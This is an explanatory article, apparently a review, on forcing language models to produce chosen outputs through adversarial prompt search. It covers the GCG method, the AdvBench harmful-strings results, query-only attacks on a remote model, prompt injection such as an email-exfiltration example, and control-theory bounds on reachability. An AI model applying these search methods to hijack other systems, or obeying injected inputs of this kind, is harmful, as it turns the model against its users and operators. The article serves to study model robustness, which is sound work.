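# Forcing a language model to produce a chosen output: what prompt search shows about control by hostile inputs

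## What it means to force an output

In a fixed-target search, an evaluator first chooses a target string, such as a forbidden sentence, a random number or a wrong answer to a question, and then looks for an input that makes a language model output it. If such searches often succeed with little effort, then whoever controls the model's input has a good deal of control over its output, and that may include people the developer never meant to have any. The method needs only a model, a list of targets and a rule for what counts as a hit, but the choice of each affects what a success rate means.

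### From input to reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a paragraph, software picks one next token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) breaks this loop into three steps. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023, *Taming AI Bots*).

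Whether an input forces an output depends heavily on the rule for picking each token. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.1 turns up about one time in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the likely tokens, and greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature goes to zero. Evaluators like greedy decoding because each input then gives one output, and anyone with the same model can repeat a success.

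That holds less firmly for commercial services. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load, which can change the result for any one of them. An input may therefore produce the target output on one call and not on the next. Operators can prevent this by running the model in a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, a program for running models, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent.

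A chatbot conversation opens with a system prompt, which holds the service operator's standing instructions, followed by the user's message and the model's reply. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, with special formatting tokens marking where each part begins. Developers train the model to give the system prompt more authority than the user's message and to refuse some requests. These are learned behaviors, and no physical barrier separates one part of the text from another.

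### Two ways in

In the simpler case, the attacker is the user and types the hostile input. In prompt injection, the attacker hides the input in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for someone else. That user is then the victim and may never see the hostile text.

Before chatbots were in wide use, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that an adversary could alter a web page to make a search engine or home assistant read out a vulgar or malicious answer. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, repeat a later example in which an assistant that reads and answers email receives a hostile message, copies the user's whole inbox to the sender and deletes the evidence. They add that the possible harm depends on how the model is deployed.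 A chatbot that only returns text can, at worst, give its user information that the operator wanted to withhold, whereas a model that sends mail or moves a robot can act on the attacker's behalf.

### The search, stated formally

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the target string and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, given $x$, produces $y$. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, state the problem as finding the $x$ that makes $p(y \mid x)$ as large as possible. An attacker seldom controls everything the model reads, so a fuller version, close to the one that Geiping and colleagues use, fixes the text on either side:

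$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} \; p(y \mid c_1, x, c_2)$$

Here $c_1$ is whatever comes before the attack, such as the system prompt, and $c_2$ is whatever comes between the attack and the reply. $X$ is the set of permitted inputs, which may be limited by length or alphabet. For example, Geiping and colleagues ran some searches over Chinese characters only and others over non-letter symbols only. The search budget consists of the limits on length, the number of queries, the computing time and any human hours.

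Trying every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token prompts. Search methods instead start from some prompt, repeatedly change a token or two, and keep the changes that raise $p(y \mid x)$.

Raising the probability of a target output does not guarantee that the model will produce it. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) look for an input $x$ whose greedy output equals the target $y$. That condition is either true or false, so it can't show whether a search is getting closer, and they maximize the probability $p(y \mid x)$ instead. If $p(y \mid x)$ exceeds one half, greedy decoding must produce $y$. This is because $p(y \mid x)$ is the product of the token probabilities, so each of them must also exceed one half, which makes each target token the most likely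 choice at its step. Below one half, greedy decoding may or may not produce $y$. If the target has ten tokens at 0.4 each, and every alternative is less likely, its probability is only about one in ten thousand, but greedy decoding still produces it. If nine tokens are near certain and the tenth has probability 0.45 while another token has 0.55, the target's probability is about 0.45, but greedy decoding does not produce it.

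### Reachable outputs

An output $y$ is reachable from a starting text if some permitted added input makes the model produce $y$. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) took the term from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how signals steer a system such as an aircraft, and defined it this way for language models. The reachable set contains all such outputs, and it depends on how long the added input may be. A successful search proves that an output belongs to the set, so the outputs found this way are a lower bound on what the model can be made to produce. If a search fails, the output may still be reachable.

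A model that samples at random may, on rare occasions, produce nearly any output, so the definition has to account for probability. Soatto and colleagues therefore distinguish outputs that a prompt can reach with some small probability from outputs that it can reach almost certainly. An attacker who gets one try cares about the second kind, but the first may be enough for one who can try a million times.

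*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, can in principle produce any output if given the right input. Each layer computes a change from a normalized copy of its input and adds that change to the input. Normalization keeps the change below a fixed size however large the input grows. A classical fixed-point theorem then guarantees that, for any desired result, there is some input that equals that result once its change is added. As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab made the last layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article.

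The theorem assumes direct control over the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its tokens. Those numbers can vary continuously, but someone typing a prompt can only choose tokens from a finite vocabulary, and Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly cover attacks by prompt. Proving that an input exists also puts no limit on how much computation it takes to find it. Whether typed text can force a chosen output still has to be tested by experiment.

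### What counts as a hit

The strictest rule is exact match, which requires the output to equal the target token for token. Checking for a match requires no judgment, but a reply with one misplaced comma gets the same score as a reply on an unrelated topic.

A looser test counts partial matches. Geiping and colleagues sample 50 replies to each attack, measure how much of the target string each reply contains, and average the results. They call this average the attack success rate, but other researchers use that term for the share of targets hit. Under the overlap rule, a rate of 50 percent could mean that half the replies contained the whole target, or that every reply contained half of it.

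When the content of the output matters more than its wording, the evaluator needs a judge, which may be a person or a second model. In one of their two tasks, Li and colleagues describe the wanted reply in a sentence or so, and a judge model estimates whether the actual reply fits. This allows a much wider range of targets, but the search can then exploit the judge's errors. When Jones and colleagues used neural classifiers of toxic language in their search, it found text that the classifiers misclassified instead of the text the researchers wanted, so they switched to a cruder measure that scores words one at a time.

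### "Repeat after me"

A chatbot will usually repeat a sentence when asked. The prompt "repeat after me," followed by the target, therefore solves the formal problem above very well, but it shows only that the model follows instructions. Li and colleagues give this as their example of an uninteresting answer. Automated searches also drift toward it, and some of the group's own training runs settled mainly on prompts of that form. Jiang and Haghtalab observe that the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, can reach every output too.

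Researchers have tried to rule out such solutions with explicit restrictions. Jones and colleagues forbade any token to appear in both the prompt and the output. Bhargava and colleagues set aside the case in which the added input contains the target. These restrictions prevent copying, but they still allow prompts that get the target through an ordinary request. For example, a question about the capital of France can share no tokens with the answer "Paris," and nobody would call that answer forced.

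Whether a hit is evidence about hostile control depends on what the model was supposed to do with the input. It is evidence if the developer trained the model to refuse the output, because the training has then failed for at least one input. It is also evidence if the output violates an instruction of higher authority. Geiping and colleagues, for instance, found an input that made a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 print its system prompt although its instructions told it not to. Finally, a hit is evidence if no reader could see the request in the input. In another of their attacks on the same model, the input consisted of Chinese characters that make no sense to a Chinese speaker, yet the reply contained a web address the researchers had chosen. This result would matter even if the address were harmless, because a person checking the input could not have predicted the reply.

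Gibberish alone is weak evidence of this last condition. Several of the strings that Geiping and colleagues found for a profane reply contain the phrase itself, or a misspelling of it, among stray symbols, so they look rather like disguised requests to repeat it. They still count as evidence for Llama 2, because its training was meant to keep its replies civil, but such strings would be poor evidence if the target were a line about the weather.

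Being open to forced outputs is different from steerability, the term developers use as praise for how well a model follows legitimate requests about style, tone or persona. Research on controllable generation has a similar aim to steerability. Jones and colleagues distinguish it from their own work because it adjusts what a model produces, whereas an audit looks for what a fixed model will already do. Still, both properties depend on the model responding to its input. A model that ignored its input would resist every attack but be useless. A good writing assistant differs from a hijacked one in who is steering it and whether that person is entitled to.

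### Origins

Wallace and colleagues published an early version of the method in 2019. They searched for "universal triggers," short token sequences that push a model toward a chosen prediction whatever text they accompany. The search used the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would alter the probability of the target. It therefore required white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients, whereas black-box access gives only the replies. They first tested programs that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative movie reviews, and then systems that answer a question by marking a span of words in a paragraph. For the question-answering systems, they chose an answer beforehand, put it in the paragraph as part of the trigger, and counted only exact matches. The system for which they had built the triggers gave the planted answer to nearly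 half of the "who," "when" and "where" questions. They judged it impossible to make GPT-2, which composes its own text, produce a single fixed sentence for all users, because a good language model continues the user's words grammatically and different users write different words. They instead aimed for racist content in general. With a six-token trigger, 63 of 100 samples from the smallest GPT-2 contained a statement the researchers themselves judged explicitly racist, compared with 2 of 100 when they used only one word of the trigger. The same trigger worked 58 percent of the time on a model three times the size, for which it had not been optimized.

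In March 2023 Jones and colleagues returned to exact strings. They treated auditing as a search for an input and an output that together score well on some measure of bad behavior, with the requirement that the input produce the output under greedy decoding. An auditor can search for both, looking for any harmless prompt with a toxic continuation, for example, or can fix the output and search only for the prompt. To test the fixed version, they took 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens from an online collection and searched for prompts of two to eight tokens, on a mid-sized GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an open model about eight times larger. For three-token comments, every method they tried failed more often than it succeeded. Some of those comments may have had no working prompt, so they also calculated success rates using only the comments that at least one run of one method had reached. On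 these, their own algorithm succeeded 58 percent of the time with GPT-2. The success rate on the same model was higher, at 72 percent, for the names of the 100 sitting U.S. senators. Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-J had been trained to refuse, so the searches had no safeguard to overcome.

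## Forbidden sentences: the 2023 harmful-strings test

In July 2023, four months after Jones and colleagues published their audit of GPT-2 and GPT-J, Zou, Wang and colleagues tried fixed-target search on chatbots that, unlike those two models, refuse harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, they tested Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, open models with about seven billion parameters each. Meta had trained Llama 2 to decline harmful requests, and Vicuna presumably learned to refuse from the ChatGPT replies it was trained on. Earlier, other researchers had reported that automatic search did not reliably make such models misbehave. Zou and colleagues got Vicuna to produce 88 of 100 forbidden sentences word for word, and Llama 2 to produce 57.

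### The sentences

The targets came from AdvBench, a benchmark the group built for the purpose. Its Harmful Strings part lists sentences that a well-behaved chatbot should not write, and its Harmful Behaviors part lists requests that the chatbot should refuse. The strings include threats, profanity, discriminatory remarks, misinformation and encouragement to commit crimes. They are 3 to 44 tokens long and average 16, so a typical string is one ordinary sentence.

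The researchers wrote 100 strings themselves. To get more, they repeatedly showed an "uncensored" relative of Vicuna five of these strings, picked at random, and asked it for ten similar ones. They reported a total of 500, but Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, who later used the whole list in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), counted 574.

Zou and colleagues write that most chatbots won't produce these sentences on a direct request, but they give no figures for how often Vicuna and Llama 2 would have repeated them if simply asked. Most of the examples they print are plainly nasty, but one is a cynical remark about presidents and the law that a chatbot might well repeat without any attack.

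The attacker also learns nothing from a successful search, because they already had the sentence. The damage comes when somebody else reads the reply or when software acts on it. Hayase and colleagues mention embarrassment for the company that runs the service and, more seriously, a reply that contains a malicious command to a connected program. Such a command has to be exactly right to work, so the strings are a reasonable stand-in for it even though they are only sentences.

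### A success rule without a judge

Exact match only requires comparing two strings, but scoring replies to harmful requests is much harder. For the Harmful Behaviors, Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, and they acknowledge that a person may have to judge vague or incompetent answers. Later researchers mostly used other language models as judges, with mixed results. Ran and colleagues (2024), who assembled a toolkit of such judges called JailbreakEval, found that the field still had no common standard. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested judges on more than 3,300 replies to 238 harmful prompts, and some simple formulas that count the words a reply shares with a reference text did better than widely used judge models. An attack's measured success rate can therefore change with the judge, even if the attacked model stays the same.

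The exact-match rule is also much stricter than a test of whether a model complies with a harmful request, and meeting it evidently takes more control over the model. Hayase and colleagues took AutoDAN, a search method that works well for getting such compliance, and used it to try to make Vicuna-7B produce the strings. One version produced 1 of the 574 and the other produced none, although AutoDAN's prompts were more than three times as long as those in their own method.

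### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues call their search method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It needs white-box access. It minimizes a loss, which is a number that is high when the model is unlikely to produce the target and falls to zero when the target is certain. For a prompt $x$ and a target $y$ made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_H$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

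$$L(x) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this quantity as the model's "surprise" at the target. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.0025 gives a loss of 6. The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute with. The software calculates each term with the earlier target tokens already in place, so it can score the whole target in a single run of the model, without generating anything. The sum stops at the target's last token, so the search does not favor prompts that make the model stop writing there.

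GCG starts from an arbitrary prompt of fixed length and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position, and list the $k$ tokens at each position that look most likely to lower the loss.
2. Make $B$ copies of the current prompt. In each copy, pick one position at random and put in a token drawn at random from that position's list.
3. Run the model on every copy and compute its actual loss.
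4. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and go back to step 1.

Here is one round on an invented case, with whole words as tokens and made-up numbers. The target is "Bananas float" and the current prompt is "lamp seven of," which has a loss of 6.0. Let $k$ be 2, so that three positions give six possible replacements. Say the gradient favors "fruit" and "river" in place of "lamp," "yellow" and "that" in place of "seven," and "water" and "because" in place of "of." Let $B$ be 4, and suppose the random draw produces these four candidates:

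| Candidate prompt | Loss estimated from the gradient | Loss measured by running the model |
|---|---|---|
| **fruit** seven of | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| lamp **yellow** of | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| lamp seven **water** | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| lamp seven **because** | 5.3 | 5.8 |

The gradient ranked "fruit" first, but inserting it increased the loss. The search keeps "lamp seven water," which has the lowest measured loss. The target's probability rises nearly sevenfold, from 0.0025 to about 0.017. "River" and "that" were on the lists but were not drawn, so they were not tested. The next round computes new gradients because the old ones applied to a prompt ending in "of," and "fruit" may lower the loss now that "water" is there. Once the loss is below 0.69, greedy decoding must produce the target.

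Each round replaces one token, so the final prompt has as many tokens as the first, as *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) points out. Zou and colleagues' algorithm, as written, accepts the best new candidate even if it is worse than the current prompt, so the loss can go up in a round.

### Why the gradient can only make suggestions

A gradient gives the effect of a very small change, but a word can't be changed by a very small amount. GCG gets around this by representing each token as a list of $V$ numbers, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, multiplying this "one-hot" list by the model's table of embeddings gives the same result as looking the token up in the table. The model can then also run on a mixture, such as nine tenths "lamp" and one tenth "fruit," even though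 nobody could type one. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would start to change if a little of some other token were mixed in.

Estimating with the gradient saves computation. Vicuna and Llama 2 have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt has about 640,000 possible one-token replacements. One gradient computation estimates the effect of all of them, whereas measuring each one would take about 640,000 runs of the model in a single round.

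The estimates are rough because a replacement moves the full distance from one token to another, and the loss does not change at a constant rate over that distance. It may fall for the first tenth and then rise. Earlier methods of this kind had the same problem. HotFlip, designed to fool text classifiers, took the replacement with the best gradient. AutoPrompt, from 2020, ran the model on several promising replacements before choosing one. Jones and colleagues, in their audit of GPT-2, also averaged the gradient over several possible tokens at a position instead of relying on the current token.

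Hayase and colleagues later tested how much the gradient contributes. They first built a more efficient version of GCG, which tries one replacement at every position, picks the position where that helped most, and concentrates its search there. It needed about half as many runs of the model as the original to reach the same success rate on Vicuna-7B. They then dropped the gradient and drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary. This version lost part of the gain but still beat the original GCG by about 30 percent. The gradient therefore helps, but most of the attack's success comes from trying candidates and keeping the best.

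One could also search over mixtures directly and turn the result into real tokens at the end. Zou and colleagues found that forcing outputs with freely chosen embeddings was fairly trivial, which fits Jiang and Haghtalab's proof that some such input exists for any output. But the embeddings found this way usually match no real tokens. Two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, try to solve this problem. PEZ adjusts embeddings but repeatedly rounds them to the nearest real tokens, and computes its gradients at the rounded points. GBDA adjusts a set of probabilities over tokens and draws the prompt from them.

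### The results

Zou and colleagues ran GCG, AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on the first 100 strings, with a separate search for each string and model. The attacker controlled the whole 20-token user message, while the rest of the conversation format stayed at its default. Each search ran for 500 rounds. GCG and AutoPrompt used a list of 256 tokens for each position and tested 512 candidates per round.

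| Method | Vicuna-7B: exact matches | Vicuna-7B: loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat: exact matches | Llama-2-7B-Chat: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |

The paper's text gives 55 percent for Llama 2 in one place. The difference hardly matters, because with only 100 strings the figure is uncertain by about ten points either way.

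With 512 candidates a round, 500 rounds of search require 256,000 runs of the model for one target sentence. Those runs test only a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{90}$ prompts of that length. A modest laboratory could run this search. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for this kind of search, reproduced GCG with the original settings on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

AutoPrompt is the most informative comparison because it had the same number of candidates per round as GCG and differs from it in only one respect. AutoPrompt chooses a single position in advance and tries all its replacements there, while GCG spreads them over the whole prompt. Zou and colleagues were surprised by how much this mattered. A likely reason is that in any given round, many positions have no replacement that would improve the prompt, and AutoPrompt uses the full round on whichever position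 it has picked.

The comparison with PEZ and GBDA is less even. Each worked on 16 prompts at once for 500 rounds, or 8,000 gradient computations. Even if each of these takes as much computing as three plain runs of the model, each method used only about a tenth as much as GCG. With more computing, they might have produced a few hits, but their losses were so high that they were far from the target on most strings.

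The losses also help explain why the gaps in exact matches are so wide. They are probably averages per token, since that is what standard software computes. If so, a typical target token had a probability of about 0.9 under GCG on Vicuna, 0.6 under AutoPrompt and 0.1 under PEZ. AutoPrompt was often close, but a near miss does not count as an exact match. If each token of a 16-token sentence had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole sentence would be right only 44 percent of the time. At 99 percent per token, it would be right 85 percent of the time, so a modest improvement per token can nearly double the success rate. When any compliant reply counted, as with the Harmful Behaviors, AutoPrompt did nearly as well as GCG on Vicuna.

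Llama 2 was harder to force than Vicuna with every method that worked at all. Hayase and colleagues found the same in their own white-box tests, where the smallest Llama 2 chat model was harder to force than even the largest Vicuna. Meta's safety training may well be the reason, but the two models differ in other ways too. Zou and colleagues did not test harmless sentences of the same length, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difficulty came from resistance to forbidden content and how much came from forcing any 16-token output with 20 input tokens.

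The search could also put the target's own words in the prompt. It could choose 20 tokens, and the targets averaged 16, so the whole target would often fit. Some of the successful prompts may therefore be requests to repeat the sentence, surrounded by meaningless text, but the paper does not report how many contained their targets.

### The same strings from a remote model

All of this required the model's weights, which companies do not release for their leading models. An attacker without the weights can find a prompt on an open model and try it on a closed one. This often gets a harmful request answered, but it never produced the exact target string when Hayase and colleagues tried it between several pairs of open models. In 2024 they instead attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a remote OpenAI model, using only queries. They elicited 79.6 percent of the 574 target strings for at most 10 cents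 each, and 86.0 percent for at most 20 cents each.

Their method used a small open model instead of the gradient to shortlist candidate prompts, and used the remote model only to score them. Scoring required token probabilities as well as replies, because the loss was calculated from those probabilities. OpenAI's service returned them at the time but has since restricted that feature, which the researchers expected to make the attack much more expensive. When they reran the successful prompts, about 90 percent produced the target again, a degree of variation one would expect from a commercial service.

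Copying certainly played a part here. The researchers began each search with the target string repeated as often as it would fit in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model, tends to continue a repetition, and it produced 28 percent of the strings before any search had taken place. When searches for the first 20 strings started from random tokens instead, only two succeeded within the budget. The 86 percent is a fair measure of how easily an attacker could get a chosen sentence out of that service, but a much weaker measure of how well the model's training resisted the attack.

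Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct all date from 2023 and are old and weak by the standards of 2026, so none of these percentages is a good estimate for a current chatbot. The list of strings was still in use in 2025, when Li and colleagues used it to test a model they had trained to write the prompts. Those prompts made a newer Llama produce nearly all the strings.

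## Single next tokens: a measure taken from control theory

The harmful-strings test could not separate the effect of a chatbot's refusal training from the difficulty of getting any model to produce sixteen particular tokens. In October 2023, Bhargava and colleagues tested how far a short prompt can change a model's next token, using models with no refusal training and asking for only one token. With at most ten added tokens, they could get the token that actually came next in a Wikipedia passage more than 97 percent of the time. For tokens chosen uniformly at random from the model's whole vocabulary, the figure was 46 percent.

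### A prompt as a control signal

Control theory studies which states an input can produce in a system, such as an aircraft, and how much input that takes. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing body of work that applies these questions to language models.

Bhargava and colleagues treat the whole sequence of tokens so far as the state of the system. At each step either the user or the model adds one token, and the output is the last few tokens of the sequence. The state therefore keeps growing, whereas an aircraft's state has a fixed number of quantities. A pilot also acts while the aircraft is moving, but the user and the model never write at the same time.

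Let $x_0$ be a passage that the searcher cannot change, $u$ the prompt that the searcher adds, and $|u|$ its length in tokens. With greedy decoding, the reachable set for prompts of at most $k$ tokens is

$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \text{ makes the model produce } y \text{ given } x_0 \,\}$$

The strictest notion of control requires every possible output to be reachable from every possible passage. No experiment could establish that, because there are too many sequences to try.

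Soatto and colleagues had proposed a narrower definition in May 2023. They considered only "meaningful" sentences, which are those that can be assembled from pieces of text found on the Internet. They call a model controllable if, for every such sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it almost surely within a finite number of steps. They concluded that a well-trained chatbot is controllable, so an adversary could steer it to any state, though its designers could add safeguards against undesirable ones. This conclusion rests on the assumption that a well-trained model can produce every meaningful sentence from some meaningful input. They argue for this assumption, but their experiments concern how models represent meaning and do not test it.

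The restriction to meaningful text is also a problem for studying attacks, because the prompts that automated searches find are often gibberish. Soatto and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot predict how a model will respond to such input. Bhargava and colleagues object to the restriction for this reason and allow any tokens in the prompt and the output.

### Defining k-ε controllability

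Their practical measure replaces "every output from every passage" with a sample. Take a dataset $D$ of pairs, each consisting of a passage $x_0$ and a target $y$. A model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if

$$\Pr_{(x_0,\,y)\sim D}\left[\, y \notin R^k(x_0) \,\right] \le \varepsilon$$

$k$ is the maximum prompt length, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of targets that prompts within that length may fail to produce. A lower $\varepsilon$ means more control.

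Suppose an evaluator has 100 targets and finds one-token prompts for 30 of them, prompts of at most two tokens for 48, at most four for 71 and at most ten for 97.

| Longest prompt allowed ($k$) | Targets reached | Targets not reached | Smallest $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 48 | 52 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 71 | 29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 97 | 3 | 0.03 |

The counts are cumulative, since a one-token prompt also satisfies a limit of two. With prompts of up to ten tokens, the model is k-ε controllable on these targets for $\varepsilon = 0.03$. It also meets the definition for larger values such as $\varepsilon = 0.5$, because $\varepsilon$ is only an upper limit, so the smallest value is the most informative.

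In this example, the second, third and fourth tokens each remove about a quarter of the remaining failures, and each later token removes nearly a third. If the proportion were exactly constant, the logarithm of $\varepsilon$ would fall in a straight line as $k$ grew. Bhargava and colleagues found roughly straight lines in their real data, but they tested only up to ten tokens and leave open whether the pattern continues.

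The measure depends on both the model and the dataset, so swapping easy targets for hard ones raises $\varepsilon$ even though the model stays the same. The experimental estimate of $\varepsilon$ is more likely to be too high than too low, because a search can miss a prompt that would produce the target.

### The search procedure

The passages came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and were 8 to 32 tokens long. The search placed a prompt before each passage and checked which single token the model produced next. It could not change the passage or add anything after it. For example, if the passage were "The bridge opened to traffic in the spring of" and the target were "cheese," the search would need a prompt that made "cheese" the most probable next word.

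A system prompt comes before the text it is meant to influence, while a hostile chatbot user usually writes after the operator's text. Bhargava and colleagues consider both arrangements reasonable but tested only prompts placed before the text.

For prompts of up to three tokens, they used a method of their own, greedy back-generation:

1. Try every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prompt, and keep the one that gives the target the highest probability.
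2. If the model still does not produce the target, try every token in front of the one just kept, and keep the best pair.
3. If that fails too, add a third token in the same way.

When three tokens were not enough, the researchers switched to GCG, the gradient-guided search from the harmful-strings test. They started it from random prompts of four tokens, then six, eight and ten, and stopped at the first length that worked.

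Greedy back-generation tries every possible one-token prompt, so a failure at that length means that no one-token prompt works. For Falcon, one of the two model families tested, this takes 65,536 tries, one for each token in the vocabulary. The same vocabulary allows more than four billion two-token prompts, and the search tries only about 131,000 of them. For prompts of two or more tokens, the share of targets reached is therefore a lower bound on the share that can be reached.

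The GCG runs were also fairly small. Each tested 768 candidates a round for 34 rounds, or about 26,000 prompts. That is roughly a tenth of the number Zou and colleagues tested for each forbidden sentence. A run took about two minutes on one graphics card for a model with seven billion parameters. A longer search might well have reached more targets.

As in the harmful-strings test, some of the prompts may have contained their targets. The definition excludes only inputs that place the target where the model's output belongs, so a prompt of "cheese cheese cheese" in front of the sentence about the bridge would count as a solution. The paper gives no count of such prompts.

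### Likely and unlikely targets

Bhargava and colleagues ran this procedure on Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b (the numbers are billions of parameters). The table shows the share of targets they reached with at most ten tokens.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in Wikitext | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
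| A token drawn evenly from the likelihood ranking | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The figures for true next tokens come from 5,000 passages for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. These figures are the highest, but they are the weakest evidence of control because a competent model often ranks the true next token first, or close to it, without help from the prompt. The prompt may therefore have changed little.

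In a more demanding test, the researchers took 25 passages, or 10 for Falcon-40b, and tried to force each of the model's 75 most likely next tokens. Most of these were not what the model would have produced by itself. Still, 75 tokens are only about the top 0.1% of Falcon's vocabulary, so every target was among the continuations to which the model gave the highest probabilities. The percentages are also less certain than 1,875 pairs of passage and target would suggest, because the targets came from so few passages.

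When tokens are drawn evenly from the ranking, only about one in 870 falls among the top 75, so the 616 pairs in this test should contain about one such token. The model gave the rest a lower probability, often a very low one, after that passage. The search reached the target token in 286 of the 616 pairs.

Among those 286, a token's initial rank had almost no relation to the length of the prompt it needed. Some of the tokens that had been least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. The model's loss on the target before the search also predicted prompt length poorly, except that targets that were already fairly likely never needed the longest prompts.

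Bhargava and colleagues found that a simple prompt can sometimes produce a token that is extremely improbable in ordinary text, though they tested arbitrary tokens and not offensive ones. They conclude that measures based on likelihood cannot guarantee that an output is outside the reachable set. This matters because developers often judge a model by the probabilities it gives to text in ordinary use. Even if training has made an offensive word extremely improbable after every normal passage in a test set, an attacker might not need an elaborate prompt to get it.

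However, the flat relationship between rank and prompt length holds only among the tokens that the search managed to force, and it failed on more than half. This selection could hide a real effect. If most low-ranked tokens were very hard to force and a few were easy, prompts of ten tokens or fewer would force only the easy ones, which could look no harder than high-ranked tokens. Rank probably does affect whether a search succeeds. On Falcon-7b, the success rate was 89 percent for the likeliest tokens and 46 percent for those drawn evenly. Unlikely tokens are therefore harder to force on average, but any particular one may still be easy.

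Some of the 330 failures may have occurred because no ten-token prompt can make certain tokens follow an English passage, since many vocabulary entries are word fragments or rare symbols. Others may have needed a longer search.

### A limit on one layer

A search can show that an output is reachable, but ruling one out usually takes a proof. Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit on which outputs are reachable for self-attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

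For each token, a self-attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors, one from each token it attends to. The weights are positive and add up to one. If a prompt of $k$ tokens precedes a fixed passage, the layer's output at each position in the passage is therefore the sum of a contribution from the prompt and a contribution from the passage.

Suppose the wanted output at some position is the vector $Y^*$. Given the passage alone, the layer would produce a different vector, $Y_x$. Part of $Y_x$ lies along $Y^*$, and the rest is at right angles to it. To get exactly $Y^*$, the prompt has to cancel this misaligned part, whose length is $\lVert Y_{x,\perp} \rVert$.

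The prompt's influence is limited in two ways. Let $w$ be the largest share of the weight that its $k$ tokens can take, and let $V$ be the length of the largest vector that any of them can contribute. The prompt then adds at most $wV$. The passage keeps at least the share $1-w$, so a misaligned part of length at least $(1-w)\lVert Y_{x,\perp} \rVert$ remains to be cancelled. This is impossible if

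$$(1-w)\,\lVert Y_{x,\perp} \rVert > wV$$

Dividing both sides by $1-w$ leaves the factor $w/(1-w)$ on the right. It is the most weight the prompt can have relative to the passage, and it grows in direct proportion to $k$, because each added token can claim at most a fixed amount. The condition therefore becomes

$$\lVert Y_{x,\perp} \rVert > k\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the passage, the layer's parameters and the maximum size of the prompt's vectors. If this inequality holds at even one position in the passage, no prompt of $k$ or fewer tokens can produce the wanted output.

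For instance, if the misaligned part has length 6 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the theorem rules out every prompt of up to 11 tokens. At 12 tokens it no longer applies, but the output may still be unreachable. The calculation of $\gamma$ assumes that attention gives the prompt as much weight as the layer's parameters allow, so the bound can be loose, as Bhargava and colleagues note.

The theorem does not bound a whole model. It assumes the passage's vectors are fixed, which holds only at the input to the first attention layer. That layer mixes the prompt into them, so the next layer receives vectors that the prompt has already altered. The theorem also doesn't cover each layer's nonlinear operations or the step that adds the layer's input back to its result. Finally, the theorem concerns an exact vector, while the evaluator wants a token. Many vectors at the end of a model lead to the same most probable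 token, so ruling out one vector does not rule out the token. Bhargava and colleagues describe analyzing several layers together as an open problem.

This limit is compatible with Jiang and Haghtalab's proof that every output has some input that produces it. Their proof relies on an addition that the attention theorem leaves out, and the theorem also fixes the passage and restricts the size of the prompt's vectors.

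### What one token can and cannot show

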